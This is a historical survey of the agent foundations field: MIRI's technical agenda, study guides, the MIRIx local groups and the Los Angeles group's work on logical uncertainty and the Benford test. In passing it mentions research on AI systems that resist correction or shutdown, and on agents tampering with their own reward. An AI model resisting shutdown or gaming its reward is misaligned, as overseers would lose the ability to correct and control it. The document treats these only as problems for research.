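# Forums, Workshops and Fellowships That Built the Agent Foundations Community

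## What agent foundations is, and why it needed its own meeting places

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mostly logic and probability theory to study what it would mean for a machine to reason, decide and pursue goals well. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began it hoping that a theory of ideal agents would make it easier to build very capable AI systems that do what their makers intend. Few universities taught the subject or published on it, so MIRI and its allies created their own reading guides, local groups, workshops, summer programs and web forums for learning and debating it.

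MIRI is older than the research program. According to the wiki chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on Timelines, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in January 2013 and that April announced a shift from public outreach towards mathematical research. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also come up constantly in its history. LessWrong is the public web forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and much of the community came from it. CFAR is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in residential workshops and shares founders and staff with MIRI.

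### The technical agenda

The field's name comes from MIRI's list of open problems, usually known as the technical agenda. In it Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out six research areas. Four concern the design of highly reliable agents:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
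- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about another agent smarter than itself.

The remaining two are error tolerance (chiefly how to build a system that does not resist correction or shutdown) and value specification (how a system could learn what people want). MIRI first released the paper as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) explained that it later changed the title to make clear that this was only one possible approach to the problem.

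"Agent foundations" therefore has a broad meaning, which covers all six areas of the original agenda, and a narrow one, the formal theory of agents, which is made up of the reliability topics. MIRI seems to have put most of its effort into the reliability topics, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*.

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to argue for developing theory before there is a machine to apply it to. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, in which a program lays out the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends. Nobody can run that search in full, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares thought that general intelligence still lacked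 a comparable idealised solution. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, he wrote that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to program a machine to pursue a goal as simple as producing as much diamond as possible.

### Three of the problems

Logical uncertainty is perhaps the easiest to picture. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one chute going in and two coming out, containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops each ball into one of the two exits. Ordinary probability theory works well for someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not for someone who has the complete blueprint and cannot work through it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Any real program that tries to predict another program's behavior has the same difficulty as the person with the blueprint.

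MIRI gives two requirements for sensible probabilities about the results of computations. First, if two claims exclude each other, such as "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7", their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the computation. Second, the probabilities should follow observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should guess that 8 and 3 turn up equally often, with or without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. The 2016 paper "Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, satisfied many such requirements at once. It remains the field's best-known result, though Soares cautioned that it was not a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

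The decision problem arises when others can predict an agent's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more point whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to defect. But suppose both players are deterministic programs running the same code in separate rooms. Neither can affect the other, but they must make the same choice, so they get either 2 points each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. Standard causal reasoning goes wrong because it varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed, and so considers outcomes that cannot happen.

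This is harder to fix than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein ask what counts as a copy if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that takes the 98% match to hold whichever way it chooses expects 1.96 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting. But that calculation assumes the opponent's move would have changed along with the agent's, which is the point in dispute. A deeper problem is that a deterministic agent takes exactly one action, so asking what would have happened had it taken another means reasoning about a logical impossibility. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of such "logical counterfactuals". The agenda cited one encouraging start by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who designed programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about the opponent.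 Some of these programs reliably cooperate in a single round and still cannot be exploited.

Another problem is how a program could trust a smarter successor that it is considering building. It cannot check everything the successor would do, because a successor it could fully check would not be smarter. It has to argue in general terms that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s blocks this argument. If a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. So a system that can prove this for every P can prove anything, including falsehoods. MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

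The obstacle has partial fixes, but they have drawbacks. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) mentions that one of these fixes could make the system put off an action or a deduction indefinitely. Logical induction later supplied a weaker principle that does not lead to contradiction. Roughly, it lets a reasoner believe that if its future self is confident of a claim, the claim is probably true.

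### How small the field was

According to MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), it had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. Benja Fallenstein (listed as Benya on the agenda's title page) and Nate Soares joined in April 2014, and LaVictoire joined in March 2015. The review of 2015 counts three researchers before that year's hires (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares) and six by December, after four people had joined and Soares had moved to the non-research role of executive director.

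In June 2015, Soares said that, to his knowledge, no one outside MIRI was working towards a theoretical understanding of highly reliable advanced agents, though in the same session he named Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as someone working in the same vein. MIRI had also hosted eight visiting researchers in 2014, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop under MIRIx, its scheme for paying independent local groups to work on its problems. The whole field therefore consisted of a few paid researchers and roughly a hundred people who had spent a day or more on the problems.

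### Why the usual academic channels did not serve

Some of the isolation was deliberate. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly for being "uncrowded", and they left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because an active community already studied it. An agenda chosen this way will tend to collect subjects that no academic department covers. MIRI also took an unusual approach to subjects that departments did cover. Philosophers who write on decision theory usually ask which choice seems reasonable from the agent's point of view, while MIRI's researchers asked how to program a deterministic robot to get the right answer reliably. Soares observed in 2016 that this did not fit well into the existing literature.

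Soares said in 2015 that several journals had rejected MIRI's papers because of the "weird AI motivation", though he expected this to matter less in future. He put at least as much weight on a shortage of staff. The same three people were running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, doing the research, writing it up and trying to publish it.

The greater difficulty was finding and training people, because the work called for an unusual mixture of skills. Jessica Taylor, answering questions for MIRI (2016) on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the ideal researcher as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem and break off parts of it to formalise mathematically. When a software developer asked Soares what to study, he recommended set theory or type theory, a general AI textbook, probability, formal logic and causal graphical models, all before the agenda itself.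 No ordinary degree covers all of that. MIRI had also learned from its 2013 workshops that newcomers found it hard to contribute and needed better tutorials and more time with the problems (*Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, 2014). The plan describes MIRI, a small nonprofit, as the only place then offering full-time jobs in this research. Graduate students who liked the subject also had no supervisor to go to.

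The results often suited conversation better than journals. Many results in a young theory are definitions that almost work, or proofs that some attractive idea is impossible. The agenda reports that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable way of assigning prior probabilities to logical sentences, and that Will Sawin and Demski then showed that no computation can approximate it. That result became a technical report, but others were smaller. At a 2015 workshop Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture linking the length of proofs to counterfactuals; he and others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. Few journals would publish that exchange, but a dozen people needed to know about it. They could read it on the research forum that MIRI opened to the public in March 2015 with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). MIRI's researchers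 and collaborators published 139 top-level posts there that year.

Academia was not closed to this work. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI staff said they had much more success with academics through technical research than through strategy work, and MIRI's researchers placed papers at conferences, including a leading AI conference in 2016. Some outsiders looked at the work and were not persuaded. A critic quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, a physicist by training who worked in machine learning, found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting but complained that none had been peer reviewed. MIRI acknowledged in 2016 that research advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that took AI risk seriously, doubted that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection would matter for safety.

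This second kind of doubt seems more serious. Researchers can avoid a journal that dislikes their motivation by setting up their own forum, but moving the discussion somewhere friendlier does not answer advisers who share the motivation and still question the work. AI safety as a whole later drew a similar complaint. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" in which young researchers train, find funding and publish without ever leaving the field.

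### The way in

MIRI thought of its recruiting as a funnel, and the venues served as its stages. Newcomers read the research guide and the agenda, and joined or started a local group. Promising ones were invited to a workshop or a summer program. They then posted on the forum, and a few got a job, a part-time stipend or a grant. The purpose, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), was to "loosen our talent bottleneck".

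Some people did follow roughly this route. While working at Google, Soares went through much of MIRI's course list before its December 2013 workshop. By MIRI's account, he showed at the workshop that he could contribute in several ways, including writing. He joined the staff four months later and was running the institute by June 2015. Fallenstein had attended four workshops before being hired. Garrabrant visited in 2014, worked as a paid associate in 2015, received a job offer that MIRI credits to that summer's events, and joined in December. These are all successes, so they give little idea of how many others dropped out.

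Most of the dates below come from Timelines. The dates for MIRIx and SPARC come from MIRI, and the two dates for the new forum in 2018 come from EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

| Date | Venue |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| May 2012 | CFAR's name becomes public |
| November 2012 | MIRI holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection |
| 2014 | MIRIx begins; MIRI co-sponsors that year's SPARC, a summer program for mathematically gifted teenagers |
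| November 2014 | The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum starts, and opens to the public in March 2015 |
| July 2015 | First MIRI Summer Fellows Program, run with CFAR |
| February 2018 | First AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, run by MIRI and CFAR |
| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum appears in beta, then launches in October and replaces the 2014 forum |

MIRI no longer employs a team for agent foundations, the research it began. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that it had eliminated its agent foundations group. Demski, one of the eight visitors of 2014, was applying for grants to continue the research.

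## Research guides, reading lists and explanatory sequences

Few universities taught agent foundations, so people who wanted to work on it usually began by teaching themselves. MIRI published a course list for them in 2013 and replaced it with a research guide in late 2014. Both listed mainly textbooks. From 2018 MIRI's researchers put more effort into explaining the problems, and by 2026 a taught course covered many of the core results in a single day.

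### The course list and the research guide

In *Course recommendations for Friendliness* (2013), Louie Helm answered people who kept asking him what to study to work on Friendly AI, MIRI's term at the time for AI that reliably benefits people. He had first assumed that this was mostly a programming problem but had come to see it as mostly a mathematical one. With some of MIRI's interns, he picked 22 subjects and matched them to university courses. The list starts with cognitive science and the psychology of bias, followed by functional programming, discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory and logic. It then covers algorithms, several branches of computing (including quantum computing), probability and machine learning. The last four subjects are incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory.

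Few people cover all of that in one degree. Helm told anyone who had done most of it to get in touch, because MIRI rarely heard from such people.

Readers soon found gaps. One pointed out that the list had no game theory, which an AI will need to deal with other agents. A computer science graduate who had skipped most of the computing courses doubted that researchers needed more than a passing knowledge of them, and would have replaced some with cryptography because it shows how far provable security has got after thousands of mathematician-years of work.

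Soares credited Helm's list with starting him on the path to MIRI, and he later replaced it with his own narrower *MIRI Research Guide*, which he posted on LessWrong. He thought Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, and he kept only what a reader directly needed to understand MIRI's research at the time. Soares cut functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing, machine learning and Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he replaced three textbooks with one, *Computability and Logic* by George Boolos and colleagues. For probability, he recommended E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and a book on graphical models by Koller and Friedman. He soon dropped Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory* too, calling it "unnecessarily brutal for our purposes", in favor of Herbert Enderton's introduction to logic.

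MIRI kept a later version, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, on its own site. In it, Soares tells newcomers to learn the basics of set theory, computability, logic and probability, then choose one of the agenda's topics and read its papers in order. He asks them not to grind through material for its own sake. Once they understand one topic well, they can look for an open problem on MIRI's research forum and try to solve it, or apply to a workshop.

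Soares introduced several topics with small puzzles. For decision theory, he wrote a short program that describes a whole universe, including an agent that can output One, Two or Three. According to the agent's internal model, Two leads to the best outcome, but Two actually leads to the middling outcome and Three to the best. A reader sees the mistake at once, but saying what "would have happened" had the agent output Three raises the problem of logical counterfactuals described above. In another puzzle, an agent values diamond and recognises it by finding carbon atoms. If the agent later adopts a physics whose basic objects are protons and neutrons, it may find no carbon in its new model and start searching for "true carbon".

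At first Soares left out AI textbooks. One LessWrong commenter, who wrote AI code at home in the evenings, said this made MIRI's work worthless in practice. The commenter argued that theorists should also work backwards from designs people could build, just as search algorithms do best when they work from the start and the goal at once and meet in the middle. With ten choices at each of six steps, such a search explores about 2,000 paths rather than a million. Soares answered that MIRI was still trying to define what a safe design would be and was not yet looking for one. He compared this to Shannon defining perfect chess before anyone could program it, and said current AI techniques helped little with defining a safe design.

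Another commenter, who had some sympathy for both sides, warned that theorists who ignored practical AI research could waste years if that research showed MIRI's framework to be wrong. The framework assumed that an ideal agent acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Soares put the chance that it would prove inadequate at about 15%. The complaint had some effect. Soares put a standard AI textbook back near the end of the guide, and after MIRI took up a separate machine learning agenda in 2016, the guide included statistics as preparation for it.

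For readers ready to move beyond the textbooks, MIRI (2015) released an annotated bibliography to go with its technical agenda. Soares wrote it, sorting recent research, up to January 2015, into six topics and listing each topic's references in a sensible order for learning. In *MIRI's technical agenda*, a post about the release, he suggested reading the agenda's supporting papers first and then using the bibliography to find the latest research. One reader about to start a computer science degree at Oxford called the bibliography exactly what was needed.

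The guide also became outdated. In March 2019 MIRI added a notice that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015 and now had other advice for newcomers. In June 2022 MIRI added another notice, explaining that it was hiring less and referring people with further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a different AI safety organisation. By then a newcomer who followed the whole guide would have been preparing for the research program of 2015.

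### A worked example: Löb's theorem

Anyone working through the guide would soon run into Löb's theorem. After a MIRIx workshop talk about how often MIRI's papers used the theorem, Patrick LaVictoire expanded his notes into a primer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the primer for readers who had written proofs and programs but knew no mathematical logic.

□P means "the system can prove P", where the system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements. The theorem above is that if the system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), it also proves P.

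The argument needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods allow one to write a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that the system proves □P → P. Then:

1. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, because it can check its own proofs.
2. S and "S is provable" together give P. So if S is provable, P is provable, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself.
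3. The system already has "if P is provable, then P", so it can now prove "if S is provable, then P".
4. But that is just what S amounts to, so the system has proved S.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows quickly. Because 2 + 2 = 5 is false, saying that a system never proves it is equivalent to saying "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove its own consistency would therefore also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. One reader of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* reported being stuck on this step for 15 minutes, and LaVictoire said he should add a sentence.

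Löb's theorem comes up often in agent foundations because an agent that reasons about itself, or about agents like itself, soon has to reason about what it can prove. LaVictoire's opening example is an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which wants to build a better reasoner, Deep Thought 2.0, and runs into the Löbian obstacle described above.

In other cases Löb's theorem helps. Bárász and colleagues studied programs including FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to defect. Let P be "the two FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this, so it proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

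The same reasoning can also lead an agent to make a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. It might find a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and so take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true only because the agent never takes the $10. If the agent would act on such a proof before finding a better one, then by Löb's theorem, that proof exists. Researchers call such statements spurious counterfactuals. Soares's guide lists a partial remedy, "playing chicken with the universe", in which an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes it.

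LaVictoire alternated short courses in logic with the research that uses them, so his table of contents doubles as a list of what a reader has to learn:

| What to learn | What it helps a reader follow |
|---|---|
| Self-referring sentences and programs; Löb's theorem | The Löbian obstacle, cooperation between provers, spurious counterfactuals |
| Axioms, theories and nonstandard models | Attempts to let a system assign probabilities to its own statements |
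| The modal logic of provability and its fixed points | Contests between programs that read each other's code; decision theories built on proof |

Some readers followed the logic but asked why it mattered, since real AI systems do not decide by proving theorems. LaVictoire replied that deterministic, proof-based agents were easier to analyse and that many of the results survive in messier settings. For example, two programs can still cooperate using a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches of limited length. A MIRI researcher similarly conceded to Open Philanthropy that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, but said it would still have to handle uncertainty with limited powers of deduction. A later post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, recommends LaVictoire's survey to beginners but argues that pure formal logic is a poor model of an agent's reasoning and that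 the obstacle disappears with a better one. These answers make a reasonable case for using logic as a test bed, but a beginner still had to take on trust that lessons from proof-based agents would apply to real systems.

### Explaining the problems

The research guide did little to persuade newcomers that the problems mattered. Soares wrote that his sketches were for readers "already extending us significant charity". In October 2018, alongside the launch of the Alignment Forum, Garrabrant and Demski began a sequence of posts that explained more of the motivation. MIRI offered the sequence as text and in a shorter illustrated version.

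*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game's world, is larger than it, and affects it only through the controls. Emmy lives inside her world and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. The clearest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well.

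"Embedded Agency" groups the difficulties of Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she reasons about, under four headings. Under decision theory, she has no clean list of options with an outcome attached to each, because her choice is part of that world. Under embedded world-models, her world is too big to fit inside her head. Robust delegation is the problem of handing her goals to a later self or a successor that may be smarter than she is, and subsystem alignment is the problem of stopping her own parts from working against her. Much of this restates the technical agenda, including logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, but all of it now follows from a single picture that a reader can grasp without set theory.

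In a 2019 notice, MIRI recommended the sequence as the place to start on agent foundations. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, called it the best statement of the problems he knew, though he disagreed with the emphasis on some of them. The sequence also prompted others to write introductions. *Strange Loops*, an explainer by one reader, starts with Gödel's theorems and moves through Löb's theorem to embedded agency. A commenter there was sad that so few good accounts of MIRI-like research existed, then wondered whether they could be much better.

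A month after the sequence began, Garrabrant (2018) gave two answers in *Fixed Point Exercises* to the question of what mathematics to learn. He had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and later classes much less so, and he also suggested learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. Any continuous function from the numbers between 0 and 1 to the same range has one, because its graph starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. The self-referring sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem is also a fixed point, and an agent predicting its own behavior needs one too, in the form of a prediction that remains correct once the agent acts on it. The *Fixed Points* sequence has about 30 exercises, in sets on topology, diagonalisation and iteration, followed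 by examples from research. Participants in that year's summer program tested the exercises.

In the comments, someone asked how long it would take, studying two hours a day, to get from basic algebra and statistics to reading a MIRI paper. Another reader replied that they had been in the same position at the start of the year and could make their way through "Logical Induction" by November.

RAISE, a group that built online lessons in AI safety, began a free mathematics course in 2018 to make the early stages of study easier. The course mostly covered the set theory, logic and computability that MIRI's work required. RAISE published seven levels in about four months, then stopped to improve them. One reader of its *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* found the curriculum sparse and doubted that it would prepare someone to engage with MIRI's topics. In July 2019, after criticism, RAISE ended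 all its projects and posted the curriculum as plain text.

### Later guides and courses

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) reflects a different idea of where a theory of agents will come from. He recommends breadth over depth, and keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind to try each new tool on. His imaginary degree in agency and alignment includes information theory, causality, game theory and control theory, but not set theory. It also includes biology and economics, because cells and markets provide real examples of agent-like behavior. He thinks the core ideas of logic matter but that proving everything rigorously is tedious, and he advises skipping the standard first courses in analysis and topology. He knows no substitute for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book Soares had cut.

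The list is even longer than Helm's. In the comments to the *Study Guide*, one reader called it "legitimately too big" and advised finding a mentor instead. Wentworth said most of it had taken him five or six years, from high school through college, and he doubted anyone could cut more than a year or two from that without much better study material. Another reader returned four years later to say that they had studied this material, that the tools felt very useful for modelling the world, and that it remained to be seen whether they would help improve it. This is about as much evidence of use as any of these guides has, but it comes from readers keen enough to comment and doesn't show how many others gave up.

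Vanessa Kosoy, who uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment, published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in 2023 after a growing number of requests. She warned that she had not read every book on it in full. Most entries concern computational complexity, probability and reinforcement learning. The agent foundations section starts with a paper on decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, followed by *Embedded Agency*. Kosoy uses the list with the researchers she mentors and has kept it roughly current, adding recorded lectures on statistical learning theory in October 2025.

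Agent foundations still had no standard syllabus. In a comment on *How educational courses help build fields*, one person considered drafting a curriculum from MIRI's old guide, Wentworth's training program and a week that an introductory AI safety course had once spent on the subject. The nature of the subject may partly explain the lack of a syllabus. In *About this wiki*, Altair writes that his research group, Dovetail, presented its agenda as linked pages because agent foundations draws on many disciplines and has no settled framework, which makes a linear outline difficult.

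The Iliad Intensive is a full-time, month-long course with an ordered syllabus. It runs in person every two months for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. In *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the notes and exercises, with solutions, that about 20 contributors wrote for the April cohort in London. One day covers agent foundations, including Löb's theorem, trust in successors, logical induction and decision theory. The day before covers AIXI and the theory of preferences. Most of the month is spent on other topics, such as how neural networks learn and how to interpret them.

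The organisers reported that participants liked the course overall but found the teaching uneven, and that some were unconvinced by the choice of topics. One reader also objected to a passage on coherence arguments, a topic of the agent foundations day. The passage gives a standard argument that an agent preferring A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so a competent agent must behave as if it had a utility function. The reader had written a post disputing that argument and was surprised that the organisers did not mention it.

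## MIRIx: local groups funded to run their own workshops

On 29 May 2014 MIRI announced MIRIx, a scheme to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who wanted to organise their own workshops on Friendly AI (MIRI, 2014). MIRI offered the funding because people who had taught themselves the mathematics still needed others to work with, and it had too few researchers to meet more than a handful of them.

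MIRI set almost no conditions on what counted as a workshop. A few friends could read MIRI's papers together, scribble on whiteboards and go out to dinner, or a group could spend several days on one approach to one problem. Organisers applied through a web form, found a room and advertised the event, and MIRI reimbursed expenses such as snacks and drinks. It sometimes offered to send a researcher to a group's first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or to have one join by Skype.

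MIRI said it funded the groups to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find researchers to invite to its own workshops, and to find people to hire. By March 2015 it was already inviting promising members of local groups to its summer workshops and starting to pay the most productive ones for part-time remote research.

### How many groups, and where

The scheme grew fast at first, and MIRI counted 14 active groups in March 2015, less than ten months after the launch. It contracted one participant, James Cook, to look after them. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, or two to three per group if the number of groups stayed at about 14, though some groups may have met without claiming expenses. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) mentions only "dozens" of events for 2016. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) covers research workshops, the summer program and trials for software engineers, but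 does not mention MIRIx.

MIRI's last published list of groups has 15 entries. Five were in the United States (Cambridge in Massachusetts, Columbus, Fort Collins, Los Angeles and Seattle), one was in Vancouver, and six were in Europe (Cambridge, Oxford, Prague, Stockholm, Zagreb and Zurich). The others were in Tel Aviv, Canberra and Kagoshima (Japan). Some of the groups' contacts did research of their own. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two contacts for Tel Aviv, was a paid MIRI research associate in 2015, and Tom Everitt, the contact for Canberra, worked on how to stop a learning agent from tampering with its own reward.

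MIRI published far more about how many MIRIx groups there were than about what they did. The Los Angeles group's work is better documented because its members wrote about their meetings on LessWrong.

### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles group is slightly older than MIRIx. In December 2013 Scott Garrabrant told Abram Demski, whom he knew from the local LessWrong meetup, about an idea for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a mathematical theory. Demski replied that it was either wrong or equivalent to his own proposal for the same problem. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant writes that he "got very lucky", since Demski, whom he had thought was just a smart person at the meetup, turned out to be almost the only other person attempting the same thing.

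The two of them and others from the meetup held their first workshop on 26 April 2014, in a research institute at the University of Southern California. They originally called it a "Mini-MIRI Workshop", but Garrabrant changed the title after Alex Mennen, who later became the group's contact, pointed out that MIRI was not running it. MIRI also asked the group not to use the old name and suggested "MIRIx", by analogy with TEDx, the license for locally organised versions of the TED talks.

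In *Southern California FAI Workshop*, Garrabrant (2014) invited anyone who could follow MIRI's papers and linked to five of them as preparation. He thought there was little risk that an under-qualified person would hold the others back. Nine people came and worked from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., and MIRI paid for dinner.

Participants spent part of the day on a geometric idea. If exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities should add up to 1. Someone whose probabilities do not add up to 1 could move to the nearest set that does. These sets form a plane, so finding the nearest one is a standard projection. But starting from 1, 1 and 0, the nearest point on the plane is 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and a probability cannot be negative. Garrabrant spent most of the next day writing up the approach before he noticed this. When he published his *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, a commenter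 suggested projecting only onto the part of the plane without negative numbers. Garrabrant answered that the real problem has infinitely many dimensions, so he needed a method that could reach the answer through a series of small local corrections. He did not see how to do that under the commenter's restriction.

One attendee remembered the day differently, saying that the group split its time equally between three topics, including ways around Löb's theorem, and that the hosts kept talking about probabilities for seven hours after the official end. The attendee knew little mathematics but enjoyed the day and planned to read some of the papers before coming back.

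Garrabrant considered the workshop a success because it had introduced several mathematically minded people to the problems and made them want to do more. The group set up an email list and decided to meet monthly. A reader of the summary asked how to join the list and suggested making it a Google group, and someone later announced on LessWrong a Google group for technical discussion of Friendly AI. By the *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, on 14 June, the group was using the new name and encouraging people in other cities to host their own events.

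### The Benford test

Garrabrant and Demski dropped their original proposal and went to Berkeley in August 2014 to discuss logical uncertainty with MIRI's researchers. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group a new project, which he called the Benford test.

Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit d comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Powers of 3 follow this law, but some are far too large to compute. Write 3 ↑¹ k for 3 to the power k, and let each further arrow repeat the operation before it. Then 3 ↑² 3 is 3 to the power 27, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3 ↑³ 3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion 3s. Nobody is likely to ever know its first digit. A reasoner who has to guess quickly whether that digit is 1 should still give a probability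 of about 0.301, because the number is a power of 3 and no better information is available.

A single question of this kind is a poor test of an algorithm because, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a program that searches through every possible proof will eventually give any provable or disprovable sentence a probability approaching 1 or 0. Garrabrant therefore made the questions harder as the program gets more time. A program passes the Benford test if, within a set limit on its running time, the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

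A programmer could cheat by typing in 0.301. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, rule this out by asking for an algorithm that finds the right probability for any sequence of sentences that looks random to fast programs. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Any fast program W may try to pick out a part of the sequence where the sentences are true unusually often or unusually rarely. Among the first m sentences it picks, the share that are true must stay within

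c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

of p, where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. The allowance shrinks as m grows, at about the rate that the results of repeated coin flips settle down. A sequence decided by real coin flips would almost surely qualify.

The algorithm looks for a good reference class, meaning a set of sentences that includes the one in question and that a short program can recognise. The difficulty is choosing which class to trust. If a quarter of the sentences in a class are true, 25% seems a sensible guess for any of them, unless half of the class is easy to recognise and 50% of the sentences in that half are true. In that case, 25% is wrong for sentences in that half.

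The algorithm tests candidate probabilities between 0 and 1, each against every short program that might pick out such an exception. For each test, it finds the reference class that does best. A class does badly if the program defining it is long, or if the sentences it shares with the exception are true much more or less often than the candidate predicts. The algorithm then outputs the candidate whose worst result is least bad. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its guesses approach p on every irreducible pattern.

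The algorithm is too slow to be useful in practice, as the paper acknowledges. The proof also does not show that the algorithm passes the original test unless the first digits of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 follow Benford's law and contain no pattern that a fast program could exploit, which seems likely but is unproven. A more serious drawback, according to the paper, is that the algorithm does not try to make its probabilities consistent with one another, even with unlimited time.

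The group was the problem's first audience and probably supplied most of the paper's authors, but Garrabrant found the solution and MIRI paid for the writing. Garrabrant recalls that "we" thought about the problem for six months and repeatedly failed, and that he found an algorithm himself in March 2015. He thought it was ugly and expected writing it up to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job to do it, and MIRI made him a contractor. That June he also published one of the failures on MIRI's research forum, because he found it surprising that the approach did not work (Garrabrant 2015, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*). The paper, first released that autumn, had six authors. Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd were at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Demski was at the University of Southern California. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, from Berkeley, joined them for the version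 they published at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence.

The result mattered most because it led to logical induction. The algorithm met the second of MIRI's two requirements for logical uncertainty, that probabilities follow observed patterns, and Garrabrant set out to find one that met both. In February 2016, while walking to work at MIRI, he realised that the two requirements were special cases of one rule, which became the basis of logical induction. The rule is that if the probabilities are prices in a betting market that a gambler can see every day, no gambler who starts with a limited amount of money can make unlimited winnings.

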